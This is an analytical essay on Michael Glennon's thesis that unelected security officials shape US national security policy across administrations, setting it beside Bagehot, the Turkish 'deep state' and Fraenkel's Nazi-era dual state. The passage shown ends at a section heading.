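# Double Government: Who Makes National Security Policy When Elected Administrations Change

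## Double government and the question of who makes security policy

Double government is an arrangement in which visible institutions appear to rule while less visible ones make the decisions. The English journalist Walter Bagehot used the phrase to describe Britain in 1867. The law professor Michael Glennon applied it to the United States in *National Security and Double Government* (2014). He argues that several hundred officials in the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies set national security policy, and that the President, Congress and the courts mostly defer to them.

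Glennon started by comparing Barack Obama with George W. Bush, whose security policies Obama had criticized when he ran for president in 2008. In an October 2014 interview with Tufts Now, his university's news site, Glennon recalled that Obama had campaigned against drone strikes, the military prison at Guantánamo Bay, covert operations and surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). Glennon said Obama made very few changes to any of them as president.

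Much of the article's introduction lists policies that continued under Obama. His administration kept Guantánamo open, continued to send terrorism suspects to other countries for detention and interrogation, and claimed the power to hold American citizens accused of terrorism in military custody without trial. It also continued a cyber campaign against Iran known as Olympic Games. The NSA collected the telephone records of millions of Verizon customers every day. Glennon cites a CNN count of 283 drone strikes in Pakistan that Obama had authorised by September 2012, about six times as many as Bush authorised in eight years.

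Glennon concedes that torture is an exception. Obama ended it, though his administration declined to prosecute the people who had carried it out. John Rizzo, a former acting general counsel of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said that apart from the interrogation programme the new administration changed virtually nothing the agency was doing. Rizzo is one of sixteen officials whom Glennon names as having served under both Bush and Obama, along with Robert Gates, who ran the Defense Department, and Robert Mueller, who ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

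The long list mixes policies Obama inherited with others that began or grew under him. The 2011 air war in Libya, which he fought without the approval of Congress, was his own decision, as was the increase in drone strikes. An NSA programme that mapped Americans' social connections began after Bush had left office. Why a president does more than his predecessor is a different question from why he fails to stop what he inherited. The roster of officials is also ambiguous, because Obama himself chose or kept the most senior of them.

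Still, enough continuity remains to need explaining, and it extends beyond these two presidents. Glennon points to earlier administrations that stuck with the war in Vietnam and with missile defence. In a short essay for Oxford University Press, *From Imperial Presidency to Double Government*, he adds the example of nuclear weapons. Obama campaigned for a world without them but then approved plans for large new spending on the arsenal. Sam Nunn, a former senator, told the *New York Times* that much of this was hard to explain.

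### Bagehot's two sets of institutions

In the chapter of *The English Constitution* called *The Cabinet*, Bagehot divides old constitutions into dignified parts, which win the population's reverence, and efficient parts, which govern. In Britain, the Queen headed the dignified part, which included the House of Lords. The Prime Minister headed the efficient part, which consisted of the Cabinet and the House of Commons. Bagehot rejected two textbook accounts of his day, one in which separate bodies made, executed and judged the law, and another in which Crown, Lords and Commons held each other in balance.

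The Crown and the Cabinet needed each other because a constitution has to gain authority before it can use it. Bagehot wrote that the dignified parts of the constitution, such as the Crown, "raise the army, though they do not win the battle." He thought a Cabinet of ordinary politicians could run the country, but he did not believe it could get millions of people to obey it by itself. The Crown secured their obedience, which allowed the Cabinet to govern.

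He gave two reasons why one institution could not do both jobs. First, he thought most people cared a great deal about the theatre of government and nothing for its useful side. He invited anyone who doubted this to try an idea that educated people found obvious on their own housemaid and footman. Second, people most readily obey what they have always obeyed, so the oldest institutions command the most loyalty. But needs change, and old institutions are seldom the best fitted to current work, so that work moves to newer ones while people continue to revere the old.

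In Britain, the work of governing had moved to the Cabinet, a committee that Parliament in effect chose from its own members to run the executive. Bagehot called this near-fusion of legislature and executive the "efficient secret" of the constitution. The Cabinet could dissolve the House that had chosen it, and it met in private, usually without minutes.

Royalty, meanwhile, worked as a disguise that let the real rulers change without most people noticing. Bagehot therefore opposed looking at it too closely, warning that "we must not let in daylight upon magic." He thought a parliamentary inquiry into what the Queen actually did would end the reverence on which everything else depended.

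He argued that the educated few ruled through the imagination and habits of the many, and could not have won the same obedience by argument. He compared a country governed this way to a cone balanced on its point, which keeps falling once pushed. He feared that if the uneducated majority once began to rule, its newspapers and politicians would flatter it, nobody would tell it that the old rulers had governed better, and it would never hand power back short of a catastrophe.

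That forecast held up poorly. By 1928 British men and women could vote on equal terms and everybody knew that the Prime Minister governed, yet both the Cabinet and the Crown carried on. The secret may have been widely known even in 1867. Bagehot claimed that a London cabman would not know the way to Downing Street, but Glennon doubts that many Britons believed Queen Victoria was governing, and remarks that "Big groups keep big secrets poorly." Glennon takes from Bagehot the narrower idea that a public set of institutions and a concealed one can develop side by side, with the first supplying legitimacy and the second getting things done.

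The parallel has a major flaw, which Glennon acknowledges. Bagehot's hidden rulers were elected. Power had passed from a hereditary monarch to politicians who answered to the Commons, and Bagehot stressed that a prime minister had to defend himself there in open debate or resign. He called the result a "disguised republic" and approved of it. In Glennon's America, power has moved from elected officials to unelected ones who seldom have to defend anything in public. Bagehot's theory can explain why a façade would be useful to such people, but it gives no reason to expect them to govern well or answer to anyone.

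### The American security apparatus

Glennon gives the dignified role to the President, Congress and the courts, which he calls the Madisonian institutions after James Madison, the main architect of the Constitution. He gives the efficient role to the Trumanite network, which he names after Harry Truman, president from 1945 to 1953.

Truman signed the National Security Act on 26 July 1947. The Act created the CIA, the National Security Council, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Air Force, according to the CIA's *Intelligence Events Timeline*. It also brought the armed services under one secretary and laid the foundations of the present Department of Defense. The National Security Archive's *National Security Act Turns 75* (2022) presents these changes as part of a complete overhaul of the executive branch. The National Security Council's members include the President, the Vice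 President, the Secretaries of State and Defense and other senior appointees. Its job is to coordinate the country's security assets and information gathering, according to the Notre Dame International Security Center's *The National Security Act of 1947*. A professional staff, which Glennon puts at about 175 people, works under the members. Truman secretly added the NSA in 1952, and the public did not learn of it for many years.

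The Act had opponents. Edward Robertson, a Republican senator from Wyoming, warned that the intelligence agency could become an American "gestapo", and other conservatives spoke of a garrison state. Liberals such as Hubert Humphrey generally wanted stronger institutions to face Stalin. Truman shared some of the conservatives' fears. He accepted a clause that barred the CIA from police and internal security work, and he worried that a president would find it hard to overrule a council with soldiers in half the seats. But he also thought the armed services were already escaping civilian control. In 1949 a government commission agreed, reporting that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, had become "virtually a law unto themselves". Truman saw the apparatus that Glennon blames for the loss of civilian control partly as a way to restore it.

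It has grown a good deal since. Glennon cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found 46 federal departments and agencies doing classified security work around 2011, with the help of almost 2,000 private companies.

Career officials and political appointees run these agencies. Career officials join through the civil service or the armed forces, rise by promotion and stay when the administration changes. A president chooses political appointees, who usually leave when he does. A president can appoint between 3,000 and 4,000 people across the whole government, including those who work on domestic policy. In 2004 the Defense Department and related agencies had 668,000 civilian employees, of whom 247, or roughly one in 2,700, were political appointees.

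That ratio is striking, but it is a poor measure of authority, because the 247 sat near the top and most of the others had no say in policy whoever was president. Writing for Oxford University Press, Glennon describes the network as made up of both careerists and appointees, and the sixteen people named in his article include cabinet-level appointees as well as generals and career intelligence officers. The outlook and programmes of his "permanent" government are more lasting than its personnel.

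### Where "deep state" comes from

Readers today are likely to associate this thesis with the "deep state." The phrase translates the Turkish *derin devlet*, which originally referred to something much more violent. In *In the Hunt for the "Sultans of Smack"*, the historian Ryan Gingeras (2011) explains that Turks use it colloquially for criminal or rogue elements that have forced their way into power. He prefers a broader meaning that includes rival factions inside and outside the state, sustained in part by the heroin trade. He traces the state's practice of hiring gangsters to the last years of the Ottoman Empire, when a clandestine service called the Special Organization recruited provincial gangs as paramilitaries and used them in the Armenian Genocide.

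A collision between a car and a truck near the Turkish town of Susurluk in November 1996 made the phrase "deep state" common. *Deciphering the Deep State*, by the former American diplomat Josef Burton in New Lines Magazine, reports that the car held a Kurdish clan leader, a police general and a far-right drug baron, with cash and silenced submachine guns in the trunk. Parliamentary investigators then uncovered a network of intelligence officials, army officers, mafiosi and ultranationalists with links to hundreds of killings. Some specialists are not convinced that a hidden state lay behind it. Cook (2017), in *The Deep State Mirage in Turkey*, compares the deep state to dark matter, which people believe in without having seen it. The investigators and the skeptics can both be right, because evidence that a murderous network included police officers does not show that the network governed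 the country.

According to Gingeras's *How the Deep State Came to America* (2019), the phrase "deep state" reached American politics in early 2017, when reporters noticed it spreading among President Trump's advisers. A book by the journalist David Rohde, reviewed in New America's *The 'deep state'*, says Trump became the first president to apply it to the United States government when he shared a post in which the broadcaster Sean Hannity accused the deep state of trying to reverse the 2016 election.

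Glennon's claim differs from both uses. The officials he describes are not gangsters, and he denies that they "secretly colluded in some dark plot" to take power. He described them to Tufts Now as an amorphous group with no leader or formal structure, whose members respond quite openly to the incentives of their jobs. Hannity accused officials of working against one particular president, whereas Glennon objects that presidents of both parties take office with different promises and end up with much the same policy.

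### What would have to be true

Economists and political scientists describe this relationship more plainly: a principal delegates a task to an agent, who has interests and information of their own. Voters are the principals of a president, who is the principal of a defense secretary, and so on down to the analyst who drafts the memo. Delegation goes wrong when the agent wants something different from the principal and the principal cannot easily see what the agent is doing. Both conditions are necessary, because an agent who shares the principal's aims needs little watching, and a principal who can see the work can correct an agent whose aims differ.

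Secrecy makes security agencies harder to supervise, even for presidents. When newspapers reported in 2013 that the NSA had been listening to allied leaders, the White House said that Obama had not known. If so, the NSA was running a diplomatically risky programme without the president's knowledge. But a president caught spying on allies has good reason to deny knowing about it, so the episode is weaker evidence than it seems.

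The argument over double government tends to run together three claims about such agents:

1. Policy persists. A candidate promises to change it, wins, and the policy survives.
2. Officials cause it to persist. Had they wanted something else, or had less influence, the policy would have changed.
3. Elected leaders could not change it if they tried.

Excluding the new wars and new programmes, Glennon's list is good evidence that policy persists, but much weaker evidence that officials are the cause. The list would be the same if Obama had kept the policies because the secret briefings persuaded him, because the law left him little room, or because he feared voters would punish him after an attack. Glennon does have some testimony from insiders. He sent a 30-page draft to friends, mostly experienced people from the CIA, the State Department and the military, and says that every one of them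 told him he was right. They were well placed to know, but their friendship with him may have influenced their answers.

Showing that elected leaders could not change policy requires cases in which a president clearly wanted a change, ordered it and pressed for it, but officials' actions kept the old policy in place. The end of torture is the opposite kind of case. It is still consistent with Glennon's thesis, since he claims only that presidents have little control over the "overall direction" of security policy. In the interview he grants further exceptions, including Obama's personal order to kill Osama bin Laden and the War Powers Resolution, by which Congress tried to limit presidential war-making. He calls these departures from a norm of deference, which is reasonable for a handful of cases, but he does not say how many would cast doubt on the norm.

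## Glennon's case that permanent officials make national security policy

The survival of policies after an election does not show who kept them in place, so Glennon also has to explain how unelected officials who never planned to take power could end up deciding what presidents do. In his account, officials gain from protecting the country too much and suffer for protecting it too little. Secrecy hides which of them made a decision, agreement helps their careers, and their agencies write many of the orders that presidents sign. All of this can happen among honest people who believe they are keeping the country safe, so his argument does not depend on bad motives.

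### The people in the network

Glennon thinks the 247 political appointees in the defence agencies are too few to direct such a large organisation. He takes the figure from the political scientist David Lewis. Several hundred policymakers must therefore come from the bureaucracy. Others are "in-and-outers", such as academics, think-tank analysts and officers on loan from the armed forces.

But the network also numbers only several hundred people. A president who can place 247 people in the defence agencies alone, and more in the State Department and elsewhere, could in principle fill much of it. Not all of those appointees make policy, and Glennon thinks the agencies easily win over the ones who do. His argument therefore depends more on the agencies' influence over appointees than on the number of appointees.

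Glennon describes these officials as clever and hard-working. Most have no family money or connections, and they rose because their superiors could trust them not to cause embarrassment. They work nights and weekends, and they measure success by whether they attend the meetings where big decisions are made. He does not consider them ideologues. They try to seem moderate and, above all, tough, because colleagues stop listening to an official they think naive.

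Robert Gates is Glennon's main example of an official who lasts from one administration to the next. Gates joined the CIA in the 1960s and worked on the National Security Council staff under Richard Nixon, Gerald Ford and George H. W. Bush. In 1981 he became chief of staff to Ronald Reagan's CIA director. Questions about his part in the Iran-Contra scandal, which involved secret arms sales to Iran, blocked his first chance to run the agency, but he got the job under the elder Bush. He later ran the Defense Department for both George W. Bush and Obama. Few elected politicians last that long at the centre of security policy. But a president chose Gates for each of his top jobs, and Obama could have replaced him when he took office.

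Nobody leads the network. Its members belong to rival agencies and factions, which National Security Council staff have called "tribes", and they settle most questions among themselves before a president hears of them. Glennon cites the 9/11 Commission's account of the process under President George H. W. Bush. A committee of deputies dealt with many hard issues, and their bosses took one up only when the deputies could not agree. Agreement among deputies therefore leaves a president with less to decide. The lack of a leader also makes the network harder to control, because a president has no single person to dismiss or bargain with.

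### The cost of too much protection and the cost of too little

In Glennon's most developed mechanism, officials face an investigation if the country spends too little on security and an attack succeeds, but they benefit if it spends too much. The public pays for the excess through taxes, which the President and Congress have to raise, while the officials get bigger budgets, more staff and wider authority.

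A hypothetical example illustrates how strong this effect can be. Suppose a programme costs the public $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage from 2.1 per cent to 2 per cent. The expected saving is 0.001 times $100 billion, or $0.1 billion a year, so the public spends ten dollars for every dollar of damage it avoids. A government that weighed the cost against the saving would cancel the programme. But the official who runs it pays none of the $1 billion, and an attack might end his career, so he will want to keep the programme even if it reduces the risk only slightly.

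This can happen even if he cares about public money. The benefit in the example is one-tenth of the cost, so he will favour the programme whenever he gives a dollar of cost less than one-tenth the weight he gives a dollar of damage.

The person who would have to cancel the programme is in an even worse position. Without the programme, the yearly chance of an attack is 2.1 per cent. If an attack comes, the odds are 20 to 1 that it would have come anyway. But the public cannot see those odds, and critics will say that the programme might have stopped it. The person who cancelled it therefore risks being blamed for any attack, even though the decision raised the yearly chance of one by only 0.1 percentage points.

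Glennon calls the resulting programmes "sticky down", meaning that they are easier to grow than to shrink. This helps explain why his evidence includes programmes that Obama started or expanded as well as ones he inherited. Officials who fear being blamed for an attack have good reason to resist a president who wants to cut a programme, but little reason to resist one who wants to expand it.

The same incentive encourages officials to exaggerate. The programme in the example would have to cut the risk by a full percentage point, ten times its actual effect, to justify $1 billion to a committee that counts costs. An official who wants the money has a reason to claim the larger figure, and the evidence that might contradict him is secret. Glennon says elected politicians are the better judges of how much risk the public will accept, but to find out how large the risk is, they have to ask the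 same people who would provide the protection.

He supports this with spending figures from the journalist David Sanger. The defence budget grew by 67 per cent in real terms over a decade, and the United States spent at least $3.3 trillion responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001, or $6.6 million for every dollar that al Qaeda spent on them. That ratio means little, because the amount spent on an attack doesn't indicate how much damage it does. Spending also rises when elected leaders go to war, as they did in Afghanistan and Iraq. Glennon concedes that outsiders cannot tell how far officials have inflated particular threats. He shows only that they have a motive to do so.

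The worked example also ignores the fact that people often pay more than their expected loss to avoid a disaster, as they do when they buy insurance. And if the attack would do $1 trillion of damage instead of $100 billion, the same programme would exactly pay for itself, so a sincere disagreement about the worst case could look just like self-interest. Officials also have reasons to avoid excess, since money spent on one programme may be unavailable for another, and they can suffer for going too far. In the 1970s a Senate committee led by Frank Church publicly exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, and Glennon counts this among the episodes that reduced public respect for them.

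A bigger problem for the thesis is that elected politicians have much the same incentive. Glennon says that members of Congress dread the charge that an attack would not have happened "if only" they had voted differently. Few voters would notice the cost of overprotection, since $1 billion spread over more than 300 million Americans is about $3 each. Even a government with no permanent officials might therefore buy too much security. The asymmetry explains well why security programmes grow and last, but on its own it does not show that permanent officials make policy.

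### Secrecy and shared responsibility

In July 2013, American law prohibited further aid to Egypt if the army had taken power in a coup. The Obama administration avoided the prohibition by not deciding whether a coup had taken place. A reporter repeatedly asked the State Department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, who had made that choice. "This was agreed to by the national security team," she said, and she would not be more specific. Glennon argues that nobody is responsible when a whole team is, and that secrecy lets the network give this answer whenever anyone asks who is behind a policy.

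The exchange shows that the public could not find out who made the decision, but not that Obama had no control over it. A president who wanted to keep the aid flowing without taking responsibility for it would have welcomed the same answer. Glennon's claim about presidents needs evidence that officials keep secrets from the White House, and he has some. A White House aide testified in 1975 that the intelligence agencies were doing legally doubtful things and that the White House did not know about half of them. The aide explained that someone who is happy with a programme has little to gain by telling a president who might end it.

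Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can criticise a programme effectively. By 1988 more than three million current and former federal employees had signed agreements requiring official review before they publish anything touching on classified work. Outside experts usually have not signed such agreements, but they lack a security clearance, so they do not know what the intelligence contains. Officials who want a second opinion therefore tend to ask each other. They can easily dismiss an outsider's objection as uninformed, which it sometimes is.

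If secrecy divides responsibility among so many people that nobody can identify who made a decision, it is hard to see why fear of blame would lead officials to overprotect. They probably fear blame for attacks, which are public, more than for policy choices, which often are not. The head of an agency can expect an inquiry after a bombing, but nobody is likely to trace a decision to leave an old programme alone. Officials who expect this would guard heavily against attacks and rarely volunteer to review what they already do.

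### Conformity

Glennon says that officials in the network disagree only at the edges, "like differences over appropriate necktie width." He thinks they learn to limit their disagreements from the careers of people who disagreed more. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, once pointed out to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith that Galbraith always advised against using force. Galbraith concluded that this reputation left him attacking policy from the outside. Les Gelb, a former assistant secretary of state, later called his early support for the Iraq war a symptom of the foreign policy community's incentives "to support wars to retain political and professional credibility."

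These incentives protect old policies as well as hawkish ones. An official who proposes a new policy is blamed if it fails, but if he continues an inherited policy and it fails, the embarrassment falls on whoever started it. His superiors may also have helped design the existing policy and be proud of it. Changing a large policy means changing many small ones too, as the long argument over closing Guantánamo showed, and senior officials have little time for such changes. Robert McNamara, defense secretary during much of the Vietnam war, wrote that he and his colleagues often had no time to think straight.

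Vietnam provides the best evidence in this part of Glennon's argument. The military kept recommending gradual escalation even though it had trouble devising a convincing strategy for winning. Harold Johnson, the Army's chief of staff, could think of "no logical rationale" for the recommendations. If even he could not explain them, they probably reflected something other than the combined judgement of the military's members. Glennon's example from Afghanistan is weaker evidence. When Obama asked eighteen advisers in 2009 whether anyone favoured leaving, nobody spoke, but they may all have thought that leaving was a mistake.

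Presidents are partly responsible for this uniformity. Glennon quotes an experienced adviser, Robert Hunter, who recommended that a new president pick foreign policy officials with roughly similar views of the world, because radical disagreement causes serious trouble. A president who follows that advice is likely to end up with advisers who agree.

Conformity also protects whatever policy is currently in force. Glennon says that once a policy is final, officials rally round it even if they once opposed it. If so, the same habits should protect a new policy once a president manages to adopt it. Conformity would then make it harder to start a change, which gives officials less power than choosing the policy would.

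### Who writes the orders

Glennon says the network's members normally write the orders that a president issues to them, although most people imagine that the president decides what he wants and tells officials to carry it out. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's close adviser, made a similar point in 1967 when he wrote that presidents rarely decide anything on a clean slate, because earlier decisions have already narrowed their choices.

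One of Glennon's examples comes from the 9/11 Commission. Before the attacks, the CIA drafted a document for the president to sign, authorising a large programme of secret aid to the Taliban's enemies in Afghanistan. The agency was in effect writing its own instructions, but the National Security Council, which exists to serve the president, had asked it to. Most leaders of large organisations sign papers that their staff wrote, and a president could be expected to do the same for covert operations.

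Control over a draft matters more when it limits what a president considers. Gates described a well-known way of doing this, which he called the Henry Kissinger model, in which officials offer three options, "two of which are ridiculous, so you accept the one in the middle." Obama complained of much the same treatment over troop numbers in Afghanistan. On drone strikes, the former State Department adviser Vali Nasr recalled that the CIA, the Pentagon, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, were four united voices in the White House Situation Room. He said they mostly discouraged debate about the strikes' wider effects. Glennon adds that for significant periods all four voices belonged to holdovers from the Bush administration.

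Some decisions are made without the president's knowledge. The state secrets privilege lets the government ask a court to exclude evidence, and sometimes to end a lawsuit, on the grounds that the case would reveal sensitive information. Early in 2009, Obama's Justice Department decided to keep using the Bush administration's arguments for the privilege. According to a book by the journalist Daniel Klaidman, Obama learned of the decision afterwards from the front page of the *New York Times*.

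Officials clearly continued this policy without asking the president, but it is less clear that they stopped him from changing it. Obama knew about the decision once he had read the newspaper, and he had years to reverse it. His administration still kept claiming the privilege. The drafting of orders can explain why a policy survives the first few months of a presidency, but Glennon also needs to explain why presidents leave it in place for several more years after they know about it.

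### "Could not" and "would not"

Glennon's main claim is that presidents seldom give orders that would reverse policy, because of the political consequences. He says Obama could have ordered a complete reversal but would not have done so because the likely consequences were prohibitive. In Glennon's words, "Could not shades into would not, and improbability into near impossibility." He does not claim that officials would generally refuse a direct order, although he mentions in a footnote that Nixon had great difficulty getting the Pentagon to fly supplies to the Middle East during the war of October 1973.

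Glennon asks the reader to imagine that Obama had announced in his first days that he was reversing all the Bush policies he had criticised. Commentators, opponents in Congress and the officials who had designed the policies would have protested. Some of those officials might have resigned, staff morale would have suffered, and any later attack would have looked like Obama's fault. Presidents have limited political capital, and Glennon thinks none has ever had enough to take on the whole network. A president can challenge its policies one at a time, but may lose even then.

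Soon after taking office in 1993, Bill Clinton moved to end the ban on gay people serving in the military. After an uproar in the armed forces and Congress, he accepted "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", a compromise that let gay people serve if they kept their sexuality secret. The opposition had made ending the ban too politically damaging, so no general had to disobey an order.

Glennon also argues that presidents start such fights at a disadvantage. In a 2013 poll, 76 per cent of Americans said they had confidence in the military, compared with 36 per cent for the presidency and 10 per cent for Congress. The agencies work to keep the public's confidence. The Defense Department helped make the film *Top Gun*, reportedly charging the studio just $1.8 million for the use of its warplanes and aircraft carriers, and the studio let the department suggest changes to the script. The CIA persuaded the makers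 of *Zero Dark Thirty*, about the hunt for Osama bin Laden, to remove scenes that might have made the agency look bad.

This is a more believable account of presidential weakness than one in which officials ignore the president, but it applies to almost every unpopular decision in politics. A president could propose abolishing old-age pensions but won't, because voters would punish him. Nobody concludes from this that the officials who administer pensions secretly control pension policy. Similarly, if Obama kept a security policy because he feared the voters, then they were influencing policy as elections are meant to allow.

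It therefore matters where the political pressure against changing a policy comes from. Some comes directly from officials, when they threaten to resign, brief reporters or testify against a plan. Some comes from rival politicians and from citizens who would be frightened whatever the agencies said. Glennon tends to merge the two by arguing that officials also shape what the public fears, which they surely do to some extent. But to show that officials made a policy last, he would have to show that a president would have changed it if they had stayed neutral. Even Clinton's defeat does not clearly show this, because Congress objected as well as the military.

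The thought experiment also sets an unusually high bar, since few would expect any president to reverse the whole of security policy in a week. Obama had promised to change particular things, such as Guantánamo, and he had two terms to do it. Glennon quotes him telling his advisers, when the CIA wanted to expand its drone programme, that "The CIA gets what it wants." This could equally have been a complaint about a limit on his power or a statement that he approved.

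### Whether any evidence could count against the thesis

Glennon accepts that presidents, Congress and the courts sometimes defeat the network. He argues that the system needs these defeats because they lead voters to believe that policy depends on whom they elect, so voters keep looking for better people instead of questioning the institutions. He cites polls from the 1990s that asked separately about officeholders and institutions. In these polls, 24 per cent of respondents approved of the members of Congress, but 88 per cent approved of Congress as an institution. Similarly, 46 per cent approved of the elder Bush, but 96 per cent approved of the presidency.

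The polls support Glennon's point about how voters think. But his argument lets him answer almost any counterexample. If Obama keeps a Bush policy, Glennon can treat that as evidence of who is in control. If Obama ends one, as he did with torture, Glennon can say the change helps to "preserve the façade", as he does of court rulings against the network. The theory therefore predicts little about whether a new president will keep or change existing policies.

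It is also hard to tell which side has won a policy dispute. The political scientist Clifford Bob, in *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy*, an admiring review of Glennon's book, says it is sometimes difficult to tell which side a person belongs to. He asks where Truman himself fell, or Dwight Eisenhower, a general who became president and warned the country about the "military-industrial complex", the close relationship between the armed forces and arms makers. Officials in George W. Bush's administration pressed CIA analysts for intelligence that would support an invasion of Iraq, so pressure ran from the White House to the bureaucracy, the opposite of what Glennon's model would suggest.

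Bob thinks strengthening the president makes sense if unelected officials are the problem, but would make things worse if presidents already have too much power. He suggests that the cause may lie elsewhere, perhaps in a widespread belief in American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States has a special role in the world. Elected and unelected officials could share that belief without either group controlling the other.

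Glennon's point about the façade also conflicts with his claim that the network has no leader and no plan, because somebody would have to decide which fights to lose for it to lose just often enough. He could plausibly reply that its defeats reassure the public without anyone planning them, but then they are ordinary defeats and count as evidence against his thesis.

The remaining claim, that officials nearly always win when a president tries to change a policy, can be tested. Someone would have to list the occasions when a president tried, decide in advance who counted as a member of the network, and then see who won. Glennon never does this. He collects striking cases from several decades, most of which he picked because they illustrate his argument.

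Some of Glennon's claims are specific enough to test. He writes that a president can rarely prevail against "strong, unified" opposition from the network. If so, presidents should win more often when the agencies disagree with one another. If officials also face worse consequences for protecting the country too little than for protecting it too much, presidents should find it easier to overrule them to do more than to do less. Two decisions from 2011 fit both predictions. Obama overruled Gates when he used force in Libya and when he ordered the commando raid that killed bin Laden, and his advisers were divided over the raid. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that presidents have more freedom to act than to hold back.

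Glennon treats the thesis as something a president could disprove. When the editors of the Fletcher Forum, a journal at the school where he teaches, asked what advice he would give Obama, he said that Obama should show the American people that the book was wrong. He suggested six ways to do it:

1. Fire officials who lied to Congress and the public, beginning with Brennan, by then head of the CIA, and James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence.
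2. Appoint a special prosecutor to investigate the CIA for spying on the senators who oversee it, and Clapper for making false statements to them.
3. Let those senators publish their report on torture.
4. Stop using the state secrets privilege to obstruct lawsuits over counterterrorism.
5. Halt the bombing of Syria until Congress approved it.
6. Stop prosecuting whistleblowers who start debates that Obama said he welcomed.

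Glennon deserves credit for naming specific actions, but they are an odd test. All six were largely within Obama's own power, so his failure to take them suggests unwillingness more than inability. Most of them are about punishing officials or revealing what they did, and Obama could have taken all six without changing policy on drone strikes or missile defence. Glennon made a bolder prediction than any in the list when the interviewers asked whether any potential candidate for 2016 could challenge the network, and he answered "No."

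Glennon's recollections of the 1970s can be read as evidence of the network surviving an election or of Congress pushing it back. He told the Fletcher Forum that as a lawyer for a Senate committee he saw many of Ford's officials and secret programmes carry over into Jimmy Carter's administration. The public thought that much more had changed than really had. He told Tufts Now that double government met its first real challenge in the same decade. After Vietnam and Watergate, senators from both parties insisted on constitutional limits and passed several reforms, which he says have since worn away.

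### Why security is different from trade or climate

Politicians rely on experts in many fields. Glennon gives the examples of trade policy, which depends on econometrics that few members of Congress can follow, and climate policy, which depends on competing computer models. In the financial crisis of 2008, experts told hastily gathered politicians that the whole financial system would collapse unless they acted at once. In each case elected officials formally made a choice that they could not assess. If this kind of reliance on experts is enough to count as double government, the term applies to much of modern government.

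Glennon replies that security agencies have powers that other agencies lack. As he put it in 1981, they "do not regulate truck widths or set train schedules." They can kill people, jail them and listen to their conversations. They can also block investigations, discourage critics and conceal what they have done. He calls this "the power of irreversibility".

The phrase covers two dangers. One is permanent harm to a particular person, as when a drone strike kills the wrong man. Other fields can do permanent harm too, and a changed climate may be harder to undo than most security policies. The other danger, which is more distinctive of security policy, is that a mistake lasts because the people who could correct it do not know about it or are afraid to speak. A trade official who gives bad advice cannot normally stop journalists, judges and voters from finding out, but a security official may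 be able to, by keeping the evidence secret or by watching and prosecuting the people who reveal it.

Voters can make this worse by not paying attention, even if they are capable of understanding the issues. Glennon remarks that anyone who can follow American football can understand the arguments about drone strikes, and that nearly all the information needed to judge them is on the internet. But learning it takes time, one vote almost never decides an election, and security policy seems to stay the same whoever wins, so it is reasonable for a busy person not to bother. When fewer people pay attention, politicians have less reason to challenge the agencies, which makes paying attention even more pointless.

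Glennon worries that elected leaders will gradually lose the power to make decisions while keeping the ceremonies of office. He does not expect a coup, and considers the risk of a sudden police state trivial. He also accepts that the country gets benefits in return, including expertise, institutional memory, speed and policies that do not swing with every election. These benefits are large, and some are hard to separate from what he objects to. For example, whether a policy that elections cannot easily change seems stable or unaccountable depends on whether one likes it.

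Defenders of the agencies can also argue that too much protection is safer than too little, because Congress can always cancel a programme that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can bring back people who die in an attack. This argument depends on someone actually cancelling the programme, and Glennon's point about blame is that hardly anyone in government has a reason to.

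## Fraenkel's dual state and how it differs from double government

Ernst Fraenkel also thought that two systems of government could operate inside one state, but he was writing about a dictatorship. He argued that in Nazi Germany, judges went on enforcing contracts and property rights while the police could do as they liked to anyone whose case they called political. These police set the law aside on behalf of a leader who clearly held real power, whereas Glennon's officials get their way quietly and mostly within the law.

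### A lawyer inside the system

Fraenkel was a Jewish labour lawyer and Social Democrat who had advised the German metalworkers' union. In May 1933 the new government barred him from representing clients in court, but it lifted the ban two days later because he had served at the front in the First World War. He practised in Berlin until 1938, defending trade unionists and opponents of the regime. His lawyer's identity card let him use the city's law libraries, where he collected judgments from legal journals. Censors suppressed awkward rulings by the political criminal courts, but the journals printed many rulings from other courts, sometimes with angry notes by Nazi lawyers.

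These judgments became the main evidence in Fraenkel's *The Dual State* (1941). A French embassy official smuggled the first draft to Paris in his diplomatic luggage. In September 1938 Fraenkel learned that the Gestapo was about to arrest him. He fled to London and then to the United States (The Forward, *During WWII, a heroic Jewish lawyer warned against the dangers*, 2026), where he published the book in English. The book covers the regime before the war. Published judgments are a good record of what judges allowed the police to do, but they contain less about what the police did when they ignored a judge, because, as Fraenkel pointed out, nobody published reasons for that.

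Fraenkel had seen this happen to his own clients. Douglas Morris, a lawyer who has written a book about Fraenkel, describes the case in Justice (2021). The Nazis had taken over an association of left-wing freethinkers that ran a profitable cremation society. Employees who had lost their jobs claimed severance pay under a 1932 agreement. In July 1936 a Gestapo lawyer told the Supreme Labour Court that the state had destroyed the old association and created a new one, and that the new one owed them nothing. Fraenkel asked whether the Gestapo could dissolve a marriage. "Without doubt!" the lawyer replied. The court ruled for the employees that same day, and the Gestapo then seized the association's assets, including the money owed to the employees.

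Fraenkel later said that this case had prompted his theory. The court was still independent enough to rule against the Gestapo, but the ruling did nothing to help the people who had won it. He came to think of himself as a railway switchman, trying to keep each client on the track that led to a court. Some defence lawyers tried to get their clients convicted, since a prison sentence could keep them out of a concentration camp.

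Fraenkel called the part of government that follows statutes, court rulings and settled procedure the normative state. The prerogative state exercises "unlimited arbitrariness and violence unchecked by any legal guarantees." Its German name, *Massnahmenstaat*, means a state of measures. Its officials take whatever measure seems useful in each case and are not bound by general rules.

The civil service and the Nazi Party each operated in both the normative and the prerogative state. The party had to obey the law as an employer but not as a political movement. When its storm troopers dismissed an employee without notice and he sued for his salary, they argued that the party stood above the courts, but the Supreme Labour Court disagreed. When a party official spread a false rumour that a rival merchant was Jewish, however, a court in Düsseldorf refused to stop him, because antisemitic propaganda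 was part of his official duties.

### How the police escaped the courts

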